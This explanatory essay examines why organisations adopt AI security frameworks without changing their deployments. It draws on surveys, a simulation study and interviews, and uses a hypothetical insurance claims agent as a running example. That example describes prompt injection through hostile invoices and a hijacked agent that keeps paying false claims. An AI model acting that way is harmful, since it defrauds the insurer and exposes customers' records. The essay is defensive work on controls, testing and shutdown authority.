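If the insurer followed the frameworks, it would have an AI policy, a security assessment completed before the claims agent launched, results from hostile tests, a date for the next review and a way to stop the agent. Surveys suggest that many organisations have the policy and far fewer have the rest. The size of the shortfall is harder to establish, because the surveys asked different people different questions and security vendors paid for many of them.

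### Before there were frameworks

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) predates nearly all the frameworks. For the paper, a team at Microsoft interviewed a developer who built models and the person in charge of security at each of 28 organisations. Nearly nine in ten organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The introduction gives the count as 25 of 28, while the results section gives 22 of 25 because it leaves out three government organisations that hadn't answered the question satisfactorily.

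Only five of these organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. They should have been better prepared than most, because they had relatively mature machine learning programmes and ten of them worked in cybersecurity. Many security analysts assumed that popular tools such as TensorFlow were already secure against these attacks. One organisation that rented its models expected the provider to make them robust.

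Others had a better reason for doing little, because they faced more pressing threats. One analyst ranked targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and considered attacks on machine learning "futuristic" by comparison. Few such attacks had been confirmed at the time, so this priority was defensible.

Kumar and colleagues called for a public catalogue of attacks, modelled on MITRE's ATT&CK. ATLAS now provides one, so a lack of published guidance is a much weaker excuse than it was in 2020.

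In 2020, only three of 25 organisations said they secured their AI systems, and the nearest present-day figure looks similar. Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 300 US security leaders, reports that only 11% of CISOs had security tools designed specifically to protect AI systems. But Pentera asked only about specialised tools, and other controls can protect AI systems too. The claims agent's best protection may be a database account that can open only one policy.

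### Having a policy

Surveys published in 2026 put the share of organisations with an AI policy at between 37% and 66%. The highest figure is from IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands*, which draws on the same 113 CISOs as the findings on confidence. The others come from Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up*, the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* and *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, a poll by the professional association ISACA.

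| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IANS | CISOs | A dedicated, stand-alone AI policy | 66% |
| ISACA | Staff in audit, governance, security and privacy | A formal, comprehensive AI policy | 38% |
| Trend Micro | Business and IT decision-makers | Comprehensive AI policies | 38% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Security leaders | A formal AI policy | 37% |

Much of the spread probably comes from the adjectives the surveys use to describe policies. In ISACA's poll, another 30% had a limited policy, so 68% had a policy of some kind, close to IANS's figure. Location also matters. Trend Micro's survey covered 23 countries, and *Australian boards pressured to rush AI despite risks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 64% of Australian organisations had comprehensive policies.

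IANS also found that 61% of organisations were "aligning" to NIST's AI RMF. A CISO could truthfully say this whether the organisation had worked through every subcategory or had only started discussing the framework.

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, asked practitioners whether their organisation had a formal programme for AI risk management and compliance. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, reports that 36% said yes, up from 35% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of security teams with a role in governing AI rose from 68% to 76%. SANS put the identically worded question about a formal programme to a separate group of 57 senior security leaders, and 50% said yes.

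Bromiley treats the 14-point difference as a real difference in perception. He suggests that either the programmes exist mainly on paper or the two groups mean different things by "formal". But with only 57 leaders, the margin of error on the difference is also about 14 points. Bromiley also does not say that the two groups work for the same companies, so the leaders may work for better-organised ones.

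### Assessing a system before deployment

The World Economic Forum's figures are more encouraging. In its 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in the 2025 edition. Of all respondents in 2026, 40% said their organisation reviewed tools periodically and 24% said it reviewed them once. Another 29% said it had no process, and 7% didn't know.

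The World Economic Forum describes 64% of organisations as "assessing the security of their AI tools", but it asked only whether they had a process for doing so. An insurer with a two-page vendor questionnaire could answer yes even if its head of claims had launched an AI agent without filling it in.

The rise from 37% is also hard to interpret. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321 qualified respondents and the 2026 edition had 804, so most of the second group can't have answered the first time. The 804 included 316 CISOs and 105 chief executives, as well as academics and people from civil society. A 27-point rise is too large to be chance, but some of it could come from the change in who answered. The newer survey closed on 1 October 2025, so its figure doesn't reflect anything organisations have done since.

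Stricter wording gives a much lower number. SandboxAQ, which sells security software, surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in the United States and the EU. BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports that 28% of organisations had conducted a "full AI-specific security assessment". That article appeared a month before the Forum began its survey. Both figures could be right, since many organisations may have a process that falls short of a full assessment.

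The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2026) has the best sample, 2,112 randomly selected businesses. Of the 31% that were using, adopting or considering AI, only 24% had security practices to manage its risks. A third had no plans to introduce any, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

These figures mostly describe companies without a CISO, because 81% of UK businesses with employees are micro businesses. They also overstate the problem somewhat, because a business that is only considering AI counts as having no AI security practices, even though it has no AI to secure yet.

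Organisations also have to assess their suppliers. In the SANS survey, 69% of respondents ran AI-specific assessments of third parties, up from 57% in 2025. But 47% of respondents trusted vendors to manage their own AI risk without an audit, up from 27%. Bromiley concludes that the assessments must be form-filling. Some probably are, but an insurer, for example, might also examine a start-up closely and trust a large cloud provider without an audit.

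### Testing

Only 29% of the organisations in the IANS survey had tested their AI security. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* says the other 71% had not tested their AI systems "at all", while IANS's longer article says they had not yet conducted adversarial testing. An insurer that had run a six-week trial with honest customers but never sent the agent a hostile invoice would fit only the second description. 16% of organisations used adversarial testing as a control, presumably because some of the 29% had tested once and stopped.

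Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, got almost the opposite result in 2025. In its survey, 95% of firms had run penetration tests on their generative AI applications in the past year, according to ITPro's *Businesses are taking their eye off the ball with vulnerability patching*. If Cobalt's respondents were mostly companies that already buy such tests, the figure is weak evidence about other firms.

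Test results are firmer evidence than what people say about their testing. Half of the penetration tests that the security company CyberCX ran on AI systems in 2025 found severe flaws, about double the rate for its standard web application tests. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* reports that 32% of findings in AI and language model systems were high risk, compared with 12% of findings overall. Both companies tested only what their clients submitted, so these rates may not hold for AI systems in general.

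Cobalt's data on repairs may be more worrying. Organisations had fixed 38% of the high-risk problems that testers found in language model applications, the lowest share for any type of application. The share for serious findings across all types was 69% in the previous year's report. A company that tests a system but leaves the serious flaws it finds in place has completed the framework's testing step and gained almost no security. If a flaw can't be fixed completely, the company can still cut the system's permissions.

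### Reassessing

Assessments go out of date when a vendor replaces a model or an employee adds a connector. In the IANS survey, 60% of organisations kept a register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audited or recertified their AI inventory, so at most about 38% of those with a register did so.

Accounts used by software get even less attention, with only 14% of organisations including them in access reviews. At most of the others, a claims agent's account could gain access to every policy without this being noticed in a routine review.

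In the Forum's survey, 40% of respondents said they review "periodically", which is more encouraging but ambiguous, because the question was about assessment before deployment. Some may have meant that they re-examine each tool after launch, and others that they regularly assess new ones.

### Stopping a project or a live system

An assessment changes what an organisation deploys only if someone can act on a bad result. The security vendor Trend Micro commissioned a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers for *Securing the AI-Powered Enterprise* (2026), and 67% said they had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns.

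It is easy to read too much into that figure, because the survey doesn't show how often people gave in to the pressure. A head of claims who argues hard for the agent puts pressure on the CISO, but the CISO may still refuse, or approve the agent with a payment limit.

In Trend Micro's survey, one in seven described their concerns as "extreme" but overridden to keep up with competitors and internal demand. The wording doesn't make clear whether that is one in seven of all respondents, about 530 people, or of those who had felt pressured, about 350. Either way, hundreds of people believed that someone had overruled a serious warning, though the survey can't establish whether they were right about the danger. One respondent to the SANS survey described the job as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore."

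In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 56% of respondents didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed they could do so within an hour. The poll also found that 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding an AI system.

Not knowing how to stop an AI agent doesn't mean it can't be stopped, and some of ISACA's auditors and privacy specialists may never need to know. The employee on duty does need to know, because a hijacked agent could keep paying false claims until someone stops it.

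### Which conclusions survive?

Most of these figures come from people describing their own organisations. DSIT warns that organisations may give answers that reflect well on them, which would make the real shortfall larger than reported. Vendors have an interest in reporting a large shortfall, because it helps to sell their products. The SANS Institute (2026) lists fourteen sponsors of its survey, most of them technology or security companies. Pentera, which sells security testing, introduces its own survey by calling adversarial testing "a necessity".

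A publisher can also enlarge a gap by choosing a demanding standard. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) subtracts the 7% of organisations with advanced, real-time policy enforcement from the 73% that deploy AI tools, and reports a "66-point gap". It also reports that 23% of organisations enforce AI security at the point of action, which would make the gap 50 points. A company that uses AI only to draft memos may need neither kind of enforcement.

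DSIT won't compare its current survey with the survey the government commissioned from 2012 to 2015, because the earlier survey used different questions and a self-selected online sample weighted towards large businesses. By that standard, few of the industry surveys can be compared with one another.

Comparisons within a single survey are safer. In the IANS survey of CISOs, 66% of organisations had written policies, but 31% logged and monitored prompts, 19% had defences against prompt injection, and 15% filtered the model's output. An unusual sample or flattering answers would affect the policy figure too, so neither can easily explain the gap. Among organisations with a CISO, written policies are clearly much more common than AI-specific controls and tests.

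It is less certain whether practice is improving. The Forum recorded many more assessment processes than a year earlier, and ISACA's figure for comprehensive policies rose from 28% to 38%. But SANS found almost no change in formal programmes, and the Cloud Security Alliance reported a small fall in formal policies.

None of the surveys can show what share of organisations deploy AI unsafely, because the researchers didn't examine the systems. CyberCX and Cobalt did examine systems, but only those of their paying clients.

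### When is a gap harmful?

An organisation can do less than a framework lists and still be following it. ISO/IEC 42001 allows an organisation to leave out items if it justifies doing so, and the AI RMF lets users set their own risk tolerance. DSIT doesn't expect every business to carry out all the security checks in its survey, since the right level depends on the business's risks. The World Economic Forum says that too many controls can create friction.

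Kumar and colleagues give an example from ordinary software, where an outdated random number generator is unsuitable for protecting shared secrets but good enough for numbering a computer's processes.

Some of the 37% of organisations in the IANS survey that don't currently prioritise adversarial testing may therefore be making a reasonable choice. Suppose a test costs $15,000. The insurer can reasonably skip it for a memo-drafting tool with an expected loss of $2,000 a year, but not for a claims agent that can read every policy and has an expected loss of $300,000 a year.

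Surveys that count all systems equally obscure the difference between testing high-risk systems and testing low-risk ones. For example, two insurers might each have thirty low-risk tools and ten agents that move money. If the first tests only the agents and the second tests only the low-risk tools, the first will have tested 25% of its systems and the second 75%, although the second is much more exposed.

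A gap is harmful when the missing step could have prevented a serious loss and nothing else limits that loss. The insurer might do without a prompt-injection detector if the claims agent can open only one policy and the payment system enforces both the $500 limit and the hourly one. Omitting the detector leaves customers' medical records exposed if the agent can open every policy. A well-run company records the omission as a risk acceptance so that a reviewer can challenge the reason for it.

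The IANS data suggests that harmful gaps are likely where AI systems use external data without defences against prompt injection. In about 74% of organisations, the AI environment drew data from external sources, but only 19% had defences against prompt injection, so at least 55% used external data without those defences. Some of those sources are presumably trustworthy, and some of the systems can do little damage. To find out how many can do a lot of damage, a survey would have to ask each organisation about its riskiest system: what it can do, when someone last tested it by attacking it, which of the problems found are still unfixed, and when someone last practised switching it off.

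## Why do adopted frameworks often fail to change deployments?

Suppose the insurer adopts NIST's AI RMF. Over six months, its staff file the claims agent's purpose under Map, its test results under Measure and its payment limit under Manage. The agent then goes live on the planned date with the permissions the project team gave it at the start, including access to every policy, so adopting the framework has not changed the deployment.

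Adopting a framework has failed if a review found a serious problem, or should have found one, and nobody changed the system, its permissions or the launch date. Leaving a deployment unchanged is sometimes the right outcome. A review of a memo-drafting tool, for example, should usually end with the tool going live as planned.

Complaints that companies adopt frameworks without changing their deployments began soon after the AI RMF was released. In *Evolving AI Risk Management*, Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) called companies' implementation of the recommended practices "sporadic and selective at best" and warned that at worst it makes harmful practices look legitimate. Finta, in *Navigating the Grey Zone*, uses the term "symbolic compliance" for smaller firms that adopt visible governance measures without the organisation to support them.

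Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tried to find where adoption breaks down. They cite Kolo's (2025) paper on mid-sized enterprises, *From framework to practice*, as evidence of a gap between knowing about the AI RMF and adopting it, but they give none of Kolo's figures to show how large the gap is. As a rough comparison, RSM Canada's *AI risks and governance* (2026) reports that 35% of mid-market respondents used AI governance frameworks, though "using" a framework may involve very little.

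At least four explanations are possible. The guidance may be too general, the people who see a risk may lack the authority to act on it, the system may differ from the one the framework describes, or teams may deploy systems faster than reviewers can assess them.

### Guidance that is too general

*NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, an assessment by the analyst firm Forrester, found much of the framework generic and called for more prescriptive advice. It noted that earlier governance programmes had suffered from low adoption, limited funding and bureaucracy. In *Designing an AI Governance Program*, Stanfield (2026) similarly criticises the guidance as broad and says many organisations still lack practical, auditable ways to apply it.

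The complaint is partly justified, because the insurer's project team could satisfy Manage 1.1, the framework's item on whether to deploy, by writing "We determined that deployment should proceed."

However, the people who use these documents want only some kinds of detail. According to NIST's account of its January 2026 workshop on the draft Cyber AI Profile, participants asked it to avoid guidelines that were too specific, because these would go out of date as the technology changed. They also wanted use cases, more examples about agents, and resources to help smaller organisations with implementation. The full report, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), was published in August, and NIST's abstract lists both the profile's stability over time and ideas for specific guidance among the themes.

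NIST could meet both requests by keeping the main text stable and putting the examples in a frequently updated supplement. But people who attend a NIST workshop are probably more committed to frameworks than most managers, and anyone who gave up on the AI RMF after ten pages wouldn't have been there to give feedback.

Even a detailed document can leave open who is accountable for AI security. Workshop participants described new roles and committees for governing AI, but they hadn't settled that question. An industry group made a related criticism in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Hacking Policy Council Comment on NIST Cyber AI Profile*, asking NIST to specify governance better throughout the draft and to explain how its frameworks work together.

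### People who see the risk but can't act on it

Simons and Broniatowski, who work in systems engineering at George Washington University, distinguished understanding a framework from being able to act on it. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 play four employees of a fictional consumer lender: an enterprise executive, a line executive, a middle manager and a system owner, who represents the staff closest to the system.

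The lender had two AI systems. One was a conventional machine learning model that scored the risk of lending to an applicant. The other was a copilot, a language model that assisted the underwriters, the employees who decide on loans. Each prompt gave GPT-5.5 one role, one system and one of three problems:

- a borderline refusal of a loan, with a weak justification
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with an unclear cause
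- a gradual change in how staff used the system, including too much reliance on it

These make 24 combinations (4 × 2 × 3), and Simons and Broniatowski ran each one five times, for 120 responses. GPT-5.5 was given the AI RMF as source material and had to use it to address the problem, describe who had the authority to act, connect the response to risk and state its limits. In a separate step, a language model scored each response against a written rubric, with instructions not to reward length, polish or paperwork for its own sake.

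All 120 responses got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into tasks suited to that role, and working out who was responsible for what. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI RMF is too vague to use, but it isn't strong evidence, because a language model can absorb a long government document far more easily than a busy manager can.

The scorer then judged whether the work had "governance value", meaning that it helped the lender notice a problem, decide what to do about it or correct it. The work had to be useful to another level of the organisation and reach someone who could change something. That person's decision then had to get back to the staff who would carry it out.

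| Role | Strong connection to authority | Governance value |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 19 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The middle managers and system owners often proposed useful monitoring routines and controls, but most of these proposals didn't lead to a decision. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference between these groups and the executives to authority, because an executive can stop the use of a system or pay for repairs and a system owner usually can't. They don't conclude that the executives reasoned better. A system owner may still be the first to notice that underwriters have stopped checking the copilot's work.

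The scoring partly guarantees this result. A response's score for moving work through the organisation was the lowest of its marks on four components, and that score matched the governance-value result in every role. Every response got full marks on two of the components, so the outcome depended on the other two. One of those was the connection to authority, where executives start with an advantage. The prompts also told the executives about the problem, which a real executive might never hear of, so 30 out of 30 measures what executives could do once informed.

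Nine of the 60 responses from the lower roles showed governance value, so a person without authority can sometimes put a problem in a form that a decision-maker can use. The insurer's entry for its board did this by presenting a test result as a choice with a price and a date.

Sometimes an adopted framework doesn't change a deployment because no one has authority over it. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) lists ten causes of failure in government bodies, including a "governance vacuum". The IT, security, legal and procurement departments each have a formal mandate, but none covers AI tools that frontline staff choose for themselves, so no department is responsible when something goes wrong.

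A warning can also reach the right person and be overridden. In Trend Micro's survey, one in seven respondents described their concerns as extreme but overridden, so someone had apparently heard them. A clearer reporting line could help when nobody passes a warning on, but it won't stop an executive from overriding one. That may not even be a problem if the executive understood the risk and had good reason to accept it.

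### Systems that don't match the framework's picture

Simons and Broniatowski also scored how well the framework fitted each system. They gave a full score only if the system's purpose was clear, staff still used it as intended, and the lender could see and correct the risks from within the scope it had chosen to govern.

| Result | Risk-scoring model | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Full fit | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
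| Governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausible reduction in risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

The scoring model has obvious places to apply a control. The lender can change the score at which it refuses a loan, check the model's predictions against later defaults, and compare refusal rates between groups. The copilot's influence is harder to locate because it passes through an underwriter's judgement.

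Suppose the copilot summarises each applicant's file and suggests a decision. Underwriters disagree with 12% of its suggestions in January and 2% in June. The copilot may have improved, or the underwriters may have stopped reading the files. A test of the model's accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. The lender could find out by occasionally putting a deliberate error in a summary and counting how many underwriters notice, but it would think of doing so only if it treated the underwriters as part of the system.

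Only 22 of the 120 responses plausibly reduced a risk, and all 22 had both governance value and full fit. Another 16 had both but didn't meet the standard for reducing a risk because they didn't explain how an action would make harm less likely or less severe. Nineteen copilot responses had governance value without full fit, and none met the standard.

For overreliance on the copilot, the framework fitted in 16 of 20 responses, the best score among the copilot's three problems, but none of the 20 plausibly reduced the risk. The simulated staff could describe how underwriters' habits had changed but had no convincing way to reverse the change. Similarly, the survey in *Designing an Enhanced Enterprise Risk Management System* found that large organisations had no ready solution when their risk systems identified an ethical risk from AI.

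The simulation didn't include an agent that acts by itself, and the claims agent could resemble either system. Its payments pass through software that can enforce a limit, so in that respect it is easier to control than a copilot. If the insurer adds an employee to approve each payment, some of the risk will depend on that employee's habits, which the insurer will also have to monitor.

In all these results, a model played the roles and a model scored them. Simons and Broniatowski did not observe any organisations, and they limit their statistical claims to this simulation's responses. Their p-values are very small, but the 120 responses came from only 24 prompts. The p-values therefore show that GPT-5.5 answered some prompts differently from others, not that companies differ in the same way. "Risk reduction" means only that the scoring model found a written plan plausible.

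Simons and Broniatowski consider the test conservative because the simulated staff knew unusually well who did what at the lender. That may be right, but real staff have advantages too. A system owner can phone the CISO, find an ally in the legal department or raise the same problem every week until someone deals with it. The simulated staff could do none of this in a single written response. The experiment is best read as a test of an argument. It shows that the argument is coherent and suggests what to look for in real companies. Simons and Broniatowski propose repeating it with people.

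### Deployment that outruns review

A framework can't change a deployment if the system is in use before anyone applies the framework. An employee can adopt an AI tool in minutes, while an organisation needs months or years to write and introduce a rule, a gap that Salahuddin and colleagues call "speed asymmetry". In their example, the UK's Cabinet Office warned civil servants in 2023 not to put sensitive official data into generative AI tools, which they were already using widely.

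Salahuddin and colleagues argue that speed asymmetry makes all the other causes worse, but they base this on a literature review rather than a study of government bodies. They also rate how well five frameworks cover their ten causes, but the ratings are unreliable. In the text they describe the governance vacuum as unaddressed by all five frameworks, but in the table they rate it "Partial" for all five. They also credit the AI RMF with an "Explain function", which isn't among the four functions they list for it. Their rating of "None" for shadow AI under every framework does match their text.

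Interviews provide better evidence on speed. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people at 27 operators of communications, energy and water services between December 2025 and April 2026. Most of the interviewees were executives or senior managers. The operators face strict security regulation, so they have more reason than most organisations to review AI before using it.

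Only one of the 27 organisations reported no shadow AI, and it had blocked unapproved tools early. At another, staff were already using ChatGPT when the policy arrived, and they kept using it. Some interviewees blamed slow planning. One worked in five-year cycles, and another said an organisation on a four-year regulatory cycle could miss an opportunity if it hadn't anticipated the investment.

AI use can also escape review without staff breaking a rule. Interviewees described vendors that switched on AI features in software the organisation had already approved, sometimes mentioning the change only in small print. The approval was still valid on paper, but the product no longer behaved the same way. Others described employees who used approved tools on data they were allowed to see, but in ways nobody had assessed. In one example, an AI tool's analysis revealed a colleague's pay without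 breaching any access control.

The insurer could have this problem even with a diligent review team. If its vendor replaces the model every six weeks and a review takes eight, the insurer never finishes reviewing a version before it is replaced. Cutting the review to four weeks would still leave each version unreviewed for two-thirds of its time in use. The insurer would need tests that take days, or a contract that lets it keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

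Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also found that organisations became more tolerant when nothing visibly bad happened. Several interviewees described leaks into public chatbots as minor and preferred training to enforcement. This may be sensible for small incidents, but if the insurer's staff paste customers' files into a chatbot for a year without a complaint, managers may come to treat the practice as approved, although nobody assessed it or accepted the risk.

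The interviews are limited because senior people described their own organisations and may not know what frontline staff do. For example, interviewees reported no unapproved agents, but one said that staff had built their own document-search systems and that management found out only when the staff wanted to share them. Unapproved agents could go unnoticed in the same way.

The evidence for speed as an explanation is therefore most direct for shadow AI and for features that vendors add. Speed explains less about a system like the claims agent, which has a sponsor, a budget and a launch date known months ahead. If that agent goes live with access to every policy, the insurer probably had time to stop it, so a lack of authority is a more likely cause than speed.

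### What frameworks leave open on purpose

It may be unfair to blame a framework for decisions that its publisher deliberately left to users, such as how much risk to tolerate. The insurer's $500 payment limit would be too low for a bank that transfers house deposits, and a limit high enough for the bank would let a fraudster take far too much from the insurer.

*Cybersecurity and the NIST Framework*, by Salas-Riega, Riega-Virú and colleagues, reviewed studies from 2015 to 2024 on NIST's older, general Cybersecurity Framework. It listed flexibility among the framework's strengths but found uneven adoption. Large organisations did well at protecting systems and detecting attacks, while smaller ones struggled because they lacked resources. A small company may need a flexible framework but have nobody with the time to adapt it.

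Simons and Broniatowski also defend frameworks on the grounds that they can reveal when an organisation can't properly govern a system. Suppose the insurer works through the AI RMF and discovers it can't reconstruct why the agent opened a particular file. The framework hasn't fixed the log, but the insurer now knows it couldn't investigate a leak. It could restrict the agent to claims without medical records, postpone the launch, or have an executive accept the risk in writing.

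This defence is reasonable as long as the discovery can affect the decision. If the agent launches unchanged and the missing log is only listed in an appendix, nobody has used what the framework helped them find. Defenders also should not credit the framework for every successful deployment and blame the organisation for every failed one, because then no evidence could count against the framework.

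### Comparing the remedies

The insurer could look for the cause of its own problem by examining its last ten deployments. Each of the four explanations should leave different traces in the records:

| What the records show | Likely cause | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The review ended in statements that nobody could check | Guidance too general | Binding tiers with specific requirements |
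| Reviewers found a specific problem, but no one with authority decided what to do | Missing authority | Named decision rights |
| The system passed its tests, but staff used it in a way the tests didn't cover | Poor fit | Outside audit that includes watching staff use it |
| The system or a new feature was live before the review began | Speed | Automated checks |

**Named decision rights** require the fewest resources of these remedies. Simons and Broniatowski recommend that NIST's guidance list, for each activity, the decision it improves, the person who interprets the result, the authority needed and the possible corrections. Salahuddin and colleagues similarly want someone to be explicitly responsible for AI tools that staff adopt themselves. At the insurer, a rule might let the claims team's duty manager suspend the agent for 24 hours without asking anyone, and allow only the chief operating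 officer to restart it sooner.

Naming someone as responsible in a document doesn't give them the time, information or protection they need to act. A duty manager who is reprimanded for suspending an AI agent on a busy day won't do it again. Salahuddin and colleagues warn against giving security teams responsibility for AI without more staff, since many are already overloaded.

**Binding tiers** make some requirements compulsory for the riskiest systems. They work best when a system can't go live until it meets those requirements. For example, the insurer's payments team could refuse to create an account for any high-tier agent that lacks an approval number. The head of claims would then have to get the decision changed openly, instead of launching the agent first and finishing the paperwork later.

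Making a framework mandatory can also keep a bad process in place. The US Department of Defense requires all its services to use a risk management framework, and Paula and Shives (2025) trace the Navy's problems implementing it to the framework itself. Strict rules can also hide AI use. Several of the Australian interviewees feared that blocking public tools would drive staff to personal devices, where the organisation couldn't monitor them. Binding tiers are therefore safer for agents that need company accounts than for chatbots that anyone can open on a phone.

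**Automated checks** suit systems that change more often than a committee can meet. The insurer could run a nightly test that tries to open a second policy from the agent's account, and send the agent 200 hostile invoices whenever the vendor changes the model. Participants at NIST's workshop asked for the profile in a machine-readable format, which could make such checks easier to build. Huang and colleagues also moved toward automation by proposing executable rules, though people still have to score the controls.

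ISACA's *Automating the RMF*, which concerns a framework for ordinary cybersecurity, argues that automation reduces manual work but requires detailed planning and trained staff. Someone also has to respond to the results. At one of the Australian organisations, software for preventing data leaks raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. If each took ten minutes to investigate, the work would take about 217 hours, more than one full-time employee could provide. A nightly test also can't detect that employees have stopped reading the payments they approve.

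**Outside audit** addresses an organisation's tendency to judge itself leniently. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that an organisation can appear compliant while lacking the records to prove that it oversees its AI. An auditor who asks for those records would discover that they are missing. However, audits are slow, and the organisation usually pays the auditor. An auditor who mainly counts policies and meeting minutes could make matters worse by leading companies to produce more of them, which Simons and Broniatowski consider the easiest parts of adoption.

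A better audit would start with five high-risk deployments. The auditor would ask what the review changed in each and try to confirm one of the changes. If an insurer reports that it restricted its AI claims agent's account, the auditor can ask to see the agent try to open another customer's policy. If the review changed nothing in any of them, the auditor should ask who could have stopped a launch and when someone last did.

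Neither Simons and Broniatowski nor Salahuddin and colleagues tested their proposals in a working organisation, so which to try first is a matter of judgement. The insurer should probably begin with decision rights, because an alert, a failed tier requirement and an auditor's finding all need someone who can act on them. Before the claims agent launches, the insurer can test this by telling the duty manager that the agent has just paid a fraudster and timing how long it takes to disable the account.
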